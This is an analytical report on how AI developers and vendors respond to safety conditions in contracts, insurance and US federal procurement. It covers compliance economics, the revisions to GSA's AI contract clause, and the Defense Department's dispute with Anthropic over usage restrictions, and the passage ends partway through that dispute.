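# How AI developers respond to safety conditions in contracts, insurance and public procurement

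## What safety conditions are, and what decides whether a developer meets them

A safety condition is a term that makes payment, insurance cover or eligibility for a contract depend on a measure meant to reduce harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The measure may be a test, a published document, a security control or a limit on how people use the system. Governments can also impose such measures by law, but a safety condition is part of a deal. A buyer or insurer asks for the measure, and the company can accept the term, negotiate it or decline the deal.

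That other side can be a developer, a vendor or a deployer. A developer trains the AI model, and frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable ones. A vendor sells an AI system, and many vendors build their products on a model that another company trained. A deployer, such as a hospital, bank or government department, uses the system. A condition binds whoever signs the contract, but often only a different company is able to meet it.

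There is little published evidence on how frontier developers respond to such terms. Researchers know more about smaller vendors and firms in older industries, and economists have a well-developed theory of when a profit-seeking firm obeys a rule that somebody checks only occasionally.

### Three channels

In a private contract, the customer sets the condition and the vendor has to meet it. Microsoft has a large programme of this kind, Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance (SSPA), in which suppliers that use AI systems must enrol. A new supplier cannot start work until it has completed the compliance steps. According to Microsoft's *FY26 SSPA Program Guide*, every enrolled supplier then attests its own compliance once a year, meaning that it signs a statement that it meets the conditions. Schellman, a firm that assesses suppliers and so has an interest in the demand, reports that suppliers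 must also obtain certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, if they use AI for sensitive purposes, such as those with legal or psychological effects on individuals. These requirements apply to Microsoft's suppliers, which vary in size, and are not evidence of what a frontier developer would sign.

In an insurance policy, the insurer sets the condition, and the policyholder (a developer, a vendor or a deployer) must meet it to get or keep cover. Insurers set such conditions because a firm has less reason to prevent an accident once someone else will pay for it, a problem that economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools that insurers use against this problem, such as making cover conditional on certain risk management practices or refusing a claim when the policyholder has violated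 the policy's terms. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but the list is standard in the insurance literature. In a hypothetical example, an insurer covers a pharmacy's chatbot against claims for harmful advice, provided that a pharmacist reviews every answer about doses.

In public procurement, the customer is a government agency. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget to federal agencies, is the current American example. Agencies that buy a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad outputs, and a summary document about the model, system or data. The purpose of these requirements is accuracy and political neutrality rather than safety as such, but an agency would use the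 same process to require a safety test.

The memorandum also shows that a customer may not deal directly with the company that trained the model. Agencies often buy through resellers or software integrators, and OMB concedes that what an agency can then learn, or get changed, depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate through the intermediary. A customer can try to address this with a flow-down, which requires the main contractor to impose the condition on its own suppliers. But the flow-down binds only the contractor, which must then negotiate with the developer, and a small reseller may have very little to offer in return.

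### The legal forms of a condition

A lawyer can write the same safety measure, such as an outside laboratory's safety test of a model, into a deal in three ways. The choice affects what happens when the test is missing.

The first is a statement of fact, such as "An outside laboratory tested version 3 of the model in June." Lawyers call this a representation or, in many contracts, a warranty. It is true or false on the day the vendor signs. If it is false, the customer may be able to claim damages or cancel the contract, and an insurer who relied on it may be able to refuse a claim or undo the policy. But this example covers only version 3, and developers often change their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, warns that an auditor's accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

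A promise about conduct, such as "The vendor will have an outside laboratory test each major version before release," applies for the life of the contract. The remedy is weak because the customer has to notice that a test was skipped and, when suing for damages, normally has to show a loss. A skipped test causes no visible loss until something goes wrong.

A precondition lets the customer withhold payment without suing, so the vendor has to act first. An example is "No invoice is payable until the customer has received the laboratory's report." The insurance equivalent is a term under which the insurer owes nothing on a claim unless the policyholder followed a stated practice. OMB similarly says agencies should mark the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract", so that an agency can terminate for default if the vendor refuses to correct a breach.

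Remedies depend on the contract's wording and governing law, and agreements often use more than one form for the same measure. In practice, the forms differ in who has to act. A vendor that ignores a precondition the customer can check at the moment of payment will almost certainly face consequences, but a vendor that breaks a promise may face none if nobody notices.

### Cost and ease of checking

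Whether a developer meets a condition depends mostly on what it costs the developer and how easily someone else can verify it. Verification means that an outsider checks documents, runs tests or carries out an inspection, rather than relying on the developer's own attestation. The table rates six common conditions on both cost and ease of verification. The cost ratings are judgements based on what each measure involves, not published prices.

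| Condition | Cost to the developer | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy (rules on what customers may do with the model) | Very low; most developers already have one | Very easy to see that it exists; hard to see whether the developer enforces it |
| Model card (a published summary of a model, its tests and its known risks) | Low, once the developer has run its own tests | Easy to see that it exists; hard to confirm the contents |
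| Security certificate | Moderate: months of preparation, an assessor's fee, repeat visits | Easy to confirm with the issuer, though it may cover only part of the company |
| Independent safety test | High: fees, staff time, access for outsiders, perhaps a later launch | Middling: the report is visible, but its depth depends on the access the testers had |
| Protection of model weights | High and continuous: hardware, staff vetting, slower research | Hard: the details are secret, and a theft may leave no trace |
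| Delayed release | Potentially the highest: lost sales and lost ground to rivals | Easy to see the release date; hard to see whether the developer's own test results called for a delay |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Security specialists care about them because anyone who copies the weights has the model without the developer's safeguards.

In nearly every row of the table, a customer can easily see that a document exists but has much more trouble seeing whether it is true. OMB's minimum list consists mostly of documents that developers produce anyway, so an agency can easily check that it has received almost everything on the list. It takes the contents on trust. OMB also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. In a commentary on the memorandum, Lawfare objected that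 it lets vendors evaluate their own performance.

The conditions that are hardest to check cannot yet be checked completely, however much money is spent. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. The first corresponds to the best current practice, and the fourth would allow an auditor to rule out significant deception by the company. They judge the third and fourth levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. They also point out that a model can cause harm even if the developer uses it only internally. Delaying a release is therefore a weaker safeguard than the table suggests, because the company may already be using the model.

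There is some direct evidence that companies, frontier developers included, do more at the easy end. In 2023 and 2024 sixteen companies signed a set of voluntary AI commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public proof of each, up to the end of 2024. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, and fifteen reported inappropriate uses. These match the model card and the usage policy fairly closely. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that their adversarial testing covered every risk area in the commitment. On the security of model weights eleven of the sixteen scored zero and none scored full marks. The average was 17%. (The results section of the paper has 22.9%, but the company scores reported there add up to the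 lower figure.)

The pattern fits the table, but Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero. Some of the eleven companies also mostly do not develop their own models, so they had less to protect. The study is good evidence that outsiders cannot see weight security, but much weaker evidence that the security is missing.

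### A rule for a firm guided by money alone

Economists usually trace the modern theory of compliance to Gary Becker, who set it out formally in his 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*. A large literature followed. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), Becker recalled that the theory began with a drive to Columbia University in the 1960s, when he was late for a student's oral examination. He weighed the chance of a parking ticket and the size of the fine against the price of a car park, and left the car on the street.

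Polinsky and Shavell's survey *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005) gives the basic rule that a person who cares only about the average outcome commits a harmful act if and only if g > pf, where g is the gain from the act, p the probability of detection and f the fine. The gain can be money saved on a precaution. In one of their examples, a firm chooses between discharging a pollutant and paying to haul it to a waste site.

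A safety condition has the same structure, with one addition. A customer's main weapon is usually not a fine but the power to take its business elsewhere. A firm guided by money alone therefore complies when

c ≤ q(L + V)

where c is the cost of complying, q the chance that someone finds a breach and acts on it, L the penalty, and V the business the firm would lose. Note that q has two parts. A customer who has built its operations around a model may discover a breach and do nothing. If customers find one breach in five and act on one in four of those they find, q is 5%.

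To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose that a breach, once found and acted on, costs the developer $20m in penalties and lost business. A document that costs $50,000 is worth producing if q exceeds 0.25%, which is true of almost any value of q. A test programme that costs $5m is worth running only if q is at least 25%. At q = 5%, the expected loss from skipping the programme is $1m, so the developer skips it and comes out $4m ahead on average.

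So a single customer with ordinary vigilance gets the document but not the test. If ten such customers ask for the same test, each with $20m at stake and a 5% chance of catching and acting on a breach, the developer's expected loss from skipping it is $10m. The test still costs $5m, because one test serves all ten, so the developer runs it. Five customers would be enough to break even. But if each of the ten insists on its own version, the tests cost $50m in total against the same expected loss of $10m, and the developer skips them.

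The expected loss changes again if customers tell one another about breaches. Suppose each of the ten still has a 5% chance of finding a breach, independently of the others, but all ten act if any of them finds one. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the loss is then $200m, so the expected loss is about $80m.

In theory, a customer could write a bigger penalty into the contract instead of checking. Polinsky and Shavell show that a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection gives the right incentive. They also show that when parties are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy for the state is the highest possible fine with a low rate of detection, because detection costs money and fines do not. By the same reasoning, the amount at stake in the $5m test would have to rise from $20m to $100m at q = 5%.

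Two things limit the penalty a developer can face. First, a firm cannot pay more than it has, and Polinsky and Shavell note that deterrence falls short when the right fine exceeds the offender's wealth. A vendor with $3m in assets treats a $100m penalty as a $3m penalty. Trout calls this judgment-proofness and lists it among the distortions that insurance might correct. The second limit is specific to contracts, where a customer cannot threaten to withdraw more business than it brings. For a frontier developer with thousands of customers, V for any one of them is small next to the cost of a serious security programme. The customer's remaining option is to raise q, which costs it money. Polinsky and Shavell's model implies that some violations are worth tolerating, because catching the last few would cost more than the harm they do.

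They also explain that societies mostly leave contract law to private enforcement because the victim of a broken contract knows who broke it. This reasoning works for a late delivery but not for many safety conditions, where the customer knows who would be responsible for a breach but not that one has happened. If a developer promised strict control over who can copy its weights and then let that control lapse, the customer would still receive exactly the same service.

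Insurance has a similar difficulty when the insurer checks a condition only after a claim arrives. In that case, q is the chance of an accident multiplied by the chance that the investigation then uncovers the breach. If the accident risk is 2% a year and the investigation succeeds half the time (again invented figures), q is 1% a year. Checking the condition before issuing the policy avoids this problem, which is one reason for insurers to question applicants during underwriting, the process of deciding whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what terms.

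### When measured work displaces the rest

So far we have considered each condition separately, but in a real company they compete for the same people's time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that rewarding good work can then do harm. Its opening example is a scheme to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers would put more effort into the basic skills that the tests covered, but critics feared they would put less into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and teaching pupils to speak and write well, which the tests did not cover.

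In the formal argument, one party, the agent, divides effort between two tasks on behalf of another, the principal. The principal can measure only the first task, so it can reward only that one. If the agent does not mind which task an hour goes to, it puts each hour where the return is higher, and any positive reward for the measured task draws all the effort away from the other. A principal that needs at least some of both therefore does best to pay a flat amount and ask the agent to divide the effort sensibly. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays can be miserable for the owner. A contractor with such a bonus would hurry and neglect the care and attention to detail that the owner cannot measure. In their model, a flat payment is best even when the contractor does not mind risk.

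When the two tasks are not perfect substitutes the answer is less stark. If measurement is exact, the best reward for the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ is the value to the principal of a bit more effort on the measured task, B₂ the value of a bit more on the unmeasured one, and d the amount of unmeasured effort that each unit of measured effort displaces. (In the paper's notation d is C₁₂/C₂₂, a ratio taken from the agent's cost function.) Say B₁ is 10, B₂ is 20 and d is one half. The reward should be zero, although the measured task is worth doing and the principal can measure it perfectly. The sign of d can also go the other way. If work on the first task makes the second easier, d is negative, and the principal should reward the measured task by more than its own value.

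A similar problem could arise at a developer with a fixed number of safety and security staff. Sales depend on the model cards, certificates and completed questionnaires that customers ask for, but customers cannot see how well the company guards its weights. Managers who respond to sales will move staff towards the paperwork, and the customers' conditions will then have made the work they cannot see worse. Conditions can also improve that work. To get a security certificate, for example, a company may have to list its systems and who has access to them, which helps it guard its weights. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs from condition to condition. The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite concerns employees, so applying it to AI developers is an analogy. For example, electronics firms tended to use their own salaried sales force when they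 found individual sales hard to measure.

The analogy assumes that the agent was already doing some of the unmeasured work without a reward, because otherwise there would be nothing to displace. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking for its own sake. Questionnaires can't displace this kind of work at a developer that spent nothing on guarding its weights, and the risk is greatest with developers that were doing the most without being asked.

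Their remedies also apply here. The principal can find a better measure of the neglected task, or ask for less of the measured one. It can also assign the easily measured work and the rest to different people. A customer has no say over a developer's staffing, but it can ask for less of the measured task by sending a shorter questionnaire.

### What the rule leaves out

The compliance rule describes a firm that cares about money and estimates the odds correctly. Real developers depart from it in both directions.

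Reputation is partly a matter of money, since a breach that becomes public can drive away customers who never asked for the condition. One could add their business to V, but nobody could estimate its value reliably. Concern for reputation can also discourage compliance, because an independent test may produce a bad result. A developer that fears bad publicity will count that risk as part of c, so a test priced at $5m adds well over $5m to c.

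Staff can press a developer to meet conditions that customers cannot check. Engineers know, for example, whether the access controls on the model weights are real. They can object, resign or speak in public, and skilled researchers are expensive to replace. Staff may be the main source of pressure on developers to meet the hardest conditions in the table, but this depends on who works at the company and how much they know, and no contract term controls either.

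The law is the simplest influence on whether a developer finds a safety condition worth meeting. If a statute already requires the developer to publish a safety document, the developer can meet a customer's request for the same document at no extra cost, and the customer doesn't have to offer anything in return. But the customer also gains nothing from asking, because the document would be public anyway.

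Some developers say that they want to prevent harm from AI, and to the extent that they mean it, they will take precautions even when the rule implies that they would skip them. Self-interest also gives developers a reason to take precautions, because model weights are their most valuable property. If protecting the weights costs $30m and saves the company $20m in expected losses from theft, the net cost of meeting a customer's condition is $10m. The company still has no financial reason to count the harm that a thief might do to others.

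Errors of judgement mostly make a developer less likely to meet a safety condition. Trout lists optimism and overconfidence among the distortions, because they lead a firm to underestimate the chance of an accident. He also lists competition, which he describes in the frontier industry as an existential race for market share. A company that expects to lose everything if it comes second will give little weight to a 5% chance of losing $20m.

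These omitted forces also make it hard to tell what a condition has achieved. In the study of the White House commitments, the seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed next scored 44.6%. Neither group faced a penalty. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. For a company whose practices already largely fit a condition, c is close to zero, and a customer who sees it comply learns little about whether the condition changed anything.

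## Writing the condition: how vendors changed a US federal AI clause

A company that finds a safety condition too burdensome can try to get it changed before signing. Private negotiations rarely become public, but US federal agencies often publish important contract terms in draft and invite comments, so outsiders can see what vendors asked for and what they got. A recent example is clause 552.239-7001, written by the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the standing contracts that federal agencies use to buy commercial products. GSA published three versions of the clause between March and September 2026.

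The best-documented objections came from trade associations and large technology companies such as Palantir and Nvidia. The record has much less on what frontier developers asked for, so the episode mainly shows how vendors in general respond to a draft clause.

### From the March draft to the final clause

GSA released the first draft on 6 March, after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) called the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" but did not define that phrase. Under the draft, contractors could use only American AI systems and could not include AI components from non-American entities. The government would get an irrevocable licence to use the system for "any lawful Government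 purpose" during the contract.

The March draft also provided that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's discretionary policies. This barred restrictions that the developer imposed outside training, such as a filter applied under its usage policy, but the draft did not require retraining, so refusals trained into the model could apparently stay. The clause would override any conflicting commercial terms, including those of a developer that had signed no agreement with the government.

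Vendors at first had two weeks to respond. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA then extended the deadline to 3 April and postponed the clause. GSA published a revision on 17 June, limited to large language models (LLMs), and held a listening session in July. PSC (2026), a trade association for companies that sell services to the government, welcomed the narrower licence and the softer approach to foreign ownership but still called some terms unworkable. GSA had received more than 75 comments by the August deadline.

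GSA issued the final clause on 28 September as a class deviation, which lets it change its purchasing rules immediately and leave formal rulemaking until later. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause has applied to new solicitations since 19 October, and contracting officials may add it to existing contracts. The rulemaking will include another round of comments, which will give vendors a further chance to change the text.

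### What the vendors objected to

Many commenters complained that the clause gave duties to companies that could not perform them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement explained in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors use or integrate a model that another company developed, so they can't guarantee that the model is neutral, stop the developer's staff from reading users' content, or make the developer reveal the intermediate steps between a question and an answer. The June draft also gave contractors 30 days from the award to certify whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws or policies, information that developers typically do not share with customers.

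The Coalition proposed two protections for contractors. They would have to make only commercially reasonable efforts to get information and commitments from a developer, and they would not be liable for any breach resulting from the developer's refusal to change its standard terms, disclose proprietary information or cooperate. BSA, a software trade association, likewise told GSA that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to developers.

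Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, went further and urged GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no independent authority to make a governmentwide one (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The company also called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how someone else's model behaves.

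Nvidia was worried about developers that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Under the June draft, such a developer might owe duties to a government that it had never dealt with and whose data it would never see. Nvidia argued that no publisher could meet those duties, so the clause would exclude open models from federal contracts. Microsoft also raised concerns about open and third-party models. Nvidia also cited a July letter defending open-weight models, signed by more than 230 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The letter shows that those developers support open models in general, but not what they thought of GSA's terms on neutrality, suspension or notices.

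Companies also warned that they might have to pursue government business outside GSA's contracts. GSA has less leverage over vendors that can sell to the same agencies another way, because they have less to lose by refusing its terms.

Part of the vendors' case is strong. A publisher with no contract has promised nothing, and no developer can ensure that a language model always answers truthfully. But when the Coalition wrote that contractors "cannot" do something, it often meant that their supplier would not agree to it. For example, developers choose whether to tell customers about foreign configurations, and enough customers together might persuade them to.

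The Coalition's proposed protection from liability would have removed much of the pressure on developers to cooperate. If a developer's refusal excused the contractor, only the agency would bear the consequences. It would have no claim against the contractor, and usually none against the developer, because it has no contract with the developer.

### The three versions compared

The table uses GSA's text for the March version and published analyses for the later ones, mainly Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

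| Term | March draft | June draft and final clause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | June: LLMs that process government data. Final: purchases where an LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it | Narrowed |
| Foreign components | Banned | June: contractors must "maximize" use of LLMs from US-incorporated companies. Final: still "maximize", with protection against foreign government control | Softened |
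| Licence for any lawful government use | Irrevocable during the contract | June: narrower licence. No later reversal reported | Narrowed |
| Limits on vendors' own safety restrictions | No refusals based on a vendor's discretionary policies | Gone by June | Dropped |
| "Unbiased AI principles" | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows them | June: a duty to ensure it. Final: "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | Strengthened, then softened to "reasonable efforts" |
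| Supplier vetting | Contractor answers for its suppliers' adherence | June: "due diligence". Final: "best efforts" to conduct it | Reworded as "best efforts"; the contractor stays responsible |
| Flow-down | None required | June: separate duties for four kinds of supplier. Final: duties for subcontractors that handle government data | Added, then narrowed |
| Assessment by the government | Automated tests at any time, using its own benchmarks | Final: a right to run automated tests, including for safety | Kept |
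| Suspension | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | June: the same. Final: "at any time" | Strengthened |
| Decommissioning costs | Vendor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | June: capped. Final: capped at 25% of the affected order | Softened |
| Incident notice | Within 72 hours, for any confirmed or suspected incident | June: also incidents at third parties that handle the data. Final: only incidents that affect the LLM and may affect government data | Narrowed |
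| Change notice | Within seven days, if a change increases bias or weakens safety guardrails | Final: within seven days, if the change is "material" | Kept, slightly narrowed |

FedScoop quotes the clause's new suspension wording but paraphrases the 25% cap. The cap limits what a contractor owes for shutting the system down after the government terminates for cause, so a contractor would owe at most $500,000 on a $2m order. The June draft already included some form of cap, along with written notice and a chance to correct the problem before termination, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. Vendors had therefore won these protections in principle before they filed their August comments.

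In August the Coalition asked GSA to count only data submitted directly to the model, and to exclude tools that contractors use internally. The final clause largely does both. The Coalition also asked for contractors to own proprietary material they develop independently during the contract, and the final clause gives them that ownership, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Other commenters wanted some of the same changes, so it is hard to credit any of them to a single filing.

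The Coalition lost on other points. The clause still overrides conflicting commercial agreements. The Coalition had wanted the clause to exclude AI features in commercial products generally, but GSA expressly covered AI-enabled document and productivity tools. Contractors also remain responsible when they do not control the underlying model, as Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out, even though they may depend on the model's developer for the information the clause requires.

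Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) noted in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the June revision tightened the neutrality requirement while loosening other duties. GSA later relaxed the neutrality requirement too. Industry had opposed it, and four advocacy groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, had raised it as one of their key concerns. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University whose reaction gave FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* its title, said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was. Vendors must still supply documents and testing methods tied to the principles on request, and the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content".

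### How little of the clause concerns harm

Most of the clause is about who owns and protects the government's data, who supplies the model and whether it is politically neutral. According to published accounts of the final text, only three terms deal directly with harm the model itself might cause, and each is limited.

Under the change notice term, the contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. The clause sets no minimum level for the guardrails, so a contractor that weakens them and reports it on time has complied with this term. In the March draft, the seven days ran from when the contractor identified the change, so the agency could have been using the weaker model for more than a week before being told.

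The government's right to run its own tests could be more valuable, since it does not depend on the vendor's word. However, an agency has to choose the tests, pay for them and understand the results, and a vendor has little reason to change anything if no agency runs any tests.

The clause also requires the LLM to give the government "commercially reasonable means" to oversee and intervene in its work. A system that works in several steps must provide a summary of the steps it records. These requirements could help an official stop an AI agent before it deletes the wrong files, but they would help much less when a model gives a user dangerous instructions in a single answer.

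None of the three requires an independent safety test before the sale, secure storage of the model weights or a delay to a risky release. These are among the most expensive measures in the previous section's cost table. GSA's first draft did not require them either, so vendors' comments are not the reason they are missing.

Removing the March draft's ban on refusals based on vendors' policies may have been the change that mattered most for safety. Under that ban, a developer could have breached its contract by blocking a use it considered dangerous. The same draft required notice when safety guardrails became weaker, so it treated a vendor's restrictions both as an obstacle and as worth preserving. Vendors pushed for looser terms in general, and this one left them free to keep their own safeguards.

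The March draft restricted human review of government data to what was strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. This protects confidential information but can make misuse harder to catch, because developers also use human review to investigate suspicious use of their models. To protect data and still catch misuse, a drafter could let a small group of cleared staff look at conversations that an automated system has flagged.

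The final flow-down creates a similar problem. Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA adopted much the same principle, which makes sense for a clause about data. But if a developer supplies its model to a contractor that runs it on a government server, the flow-down does not apply to the developer, because it never handles government data. Yet the developer is the company that knows how the model was trained and what its own safety tests found. A drafter who wanted those test results would have to tie the duty to the development of the model, or require the contractor to obtain the results before the sale.

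### What M-26-04 asks vendors to hand over

GSA could not abandon neutrality, because an executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow the "unbiased AI principles". The Office of Management and Budget explained how to apply that order in memorandum M-26-04, described in the previous section. The memorandum applies across federal agencies, while GSA's clause applies to GSA's own contracts.

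Vendors can meet some items on the memorandum's minimum list with very little effort. For example, an email inbox can serve as the required way to report bad outputs. The closest thing to a safety document on the list is the model, system or data card. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) lists its contents as a summary of the training process, the risks identified, the steps taken to reduce them and the model's benchmark scores. An agency may ask for more, depending on how it plans to use the model.

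A card can be useful, particularly if an agency compares it with the cards of rival models. But the developer decides which risks to investigate and how thoroughly, and if it runs few tests, it will have few problems to report. The March draft of GSA's clause had the same weakness, since it asked vendors to use "existing commercial documentation or disclosures" to show compliance. Relying on existing documents keeps vendors' costs down but gives them no reason to do new safety work.

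The memorandum tells agencies to add its requirements to existing LLM contracts where practicable, before exercising an option to extend them. According to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the guidance expires on 11 December 2027.

### Proposals to ask for more

Some buyers and advocates want purchasing rules to require more. California has issued its own executive order, N-5-26. In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making safety review a condition of federal sales.

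A condition of that kind could change a developer's calculation. In the previous section's invented example, a $5m test was not worth running for a single customer who would probably never act on a breach. If no agency could buy a model without a completed review, the developer could not skip the review and hope nobody noticed. It would pay for the test if its profit on all federal sales exceeded $5m and every agency accepted the same test.

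The history of GSA's clause suggests what objections vendors would raise. Integrators would not want to wait for a review that only the developer could arrange. Publishers of open-weight models would ask who pays when nobody earns money from the download. Vendors would also ask whether each update needed a new review, especially for products that change every few weeks. If the first draft of a proposal addressed these points, vendors would have fewer grounds for calling it unworkable.

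A review could also become a formality. If the rule requires only that a review take place, developers will look for a quick and friendly reviewer. The drafter therefore has to specify which dangers the reviewer must test for, how much access to the model the reviewer gets and what result would block a sale.

### Telling a clarified condition from an emptied one

When vendors call a term unworkable, the drafter has to decide whether their alternative clarifies the duty or removes it. Words such as "reasonable" do not settle this, because some duties do depend on the circumstances. The drafter can describe a specific breach of the old wording and check whether it would also breach the new wording. If it would not, the drafter can consider whether the agency has lost anything it needed.

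The incident notice requirement stayed largely intact. If a vendor discovers on Tuesday morning that an intruder has copied an agency's prompts from the system, and tells nobody by Friday afternoon, it has broken the March, June and final versions alike. The final version excludes incidents at distant suppliers that could not affect government data. It also lets vendors reuse reports they already file under other federal cybersecurity rules, as long as the contracting officer gets them at the same time. These changes make the duty easier to follow, and the agency loses little.

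The final clause weakens the rule on foreign components more. Under the March draft, using a single foreign AI component would have been a breach. The final clause tells contractors to "maximize" American systems but sets no required share, so it is hard to check a contractor's claim that no American model suited the job. The draft's ban was probably too broad, since it covered any AI component developed by a non-American entity, whatever the risk. A list of prohibited suppliers would have dealt with that objection and still been enforceable. The final clause keeps one duty that is easier to enforce. Contractors must disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements, and a false answer would be a breach.

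The "reasonable efforts" standard for accuracy is a harder case. Read literally, the June duty to ensure truthfulness would have put a vendor in breach at its model's first factual error. An agency would have had to overlook nearly every breach, and vendors would soon have learned that it did. Vendors can meet the final wording, but it does not specify which efforts would be enough. A drafter could fix that by listing them. For example, the clause could require the vendor to run an agreed factual test before each major update, send the agency the score and explain any fall of more than five points.

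Supplier vetting needs the same treatment. Neither "best efforts" nor the June draft's "due diligence" specifies what the contractor must do, although FedScoop presents "best efforts" as more demanding. Contractors can show compliance through subcontractors' attestations and records of their own checks, so a contractor could collect a signed statement from every supplier and learn very little about the model. If the agency wants to know whether the model is dangerous, it should name the test report the contractor must obtain and require that report before the award.

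The new suspension right lets the government stop using a model without showing that anything is wrong with it, which is valuable in an emergency. But no particular safety measure protects a vendor from suspension, so the right alone gives vendors little reason to invest in one. An agency that relies on the model every day may also be reluctant to suspend it. A drafter could keep the emergency power and add a narrower rule that if a required safety report is more than 30 days late, the agency suspends new orders until the report arrives.

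## When the customer asks for fewer safeguards

A developer can attach a safety condition to a sale, usually a limit on what the customer may do with the model. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to remove two such limits on its use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic refused, and the Department excluded it from military supply chains. The case is direct evidence about a frontier developer, and the lawsuits that followed have made much of the correspondence public.

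The most detailed account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Many of its facts come from declarations by Anthropic staff that the government did not contest. A month later, a court in Washington ruled for the Department under a different law.

### The contract and the demand

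US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200m.

The platform companies had accepted a usage policy that Anthropic wrote for military work. It allowed more than the commercial policy, including the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

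In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another Department platform. According to Lin's order, the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's court petition dates the demand to September. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. From 4 December to 4 March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks.

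On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule. His memorandum on AI strategy required "any lawful use" wording in every Department contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would now have gone against his own policy.

The Department has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were mainly arguing about who would decide on such uses in future.

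### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he said, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

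Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page justification dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said "we are very close here". On 5 March the Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

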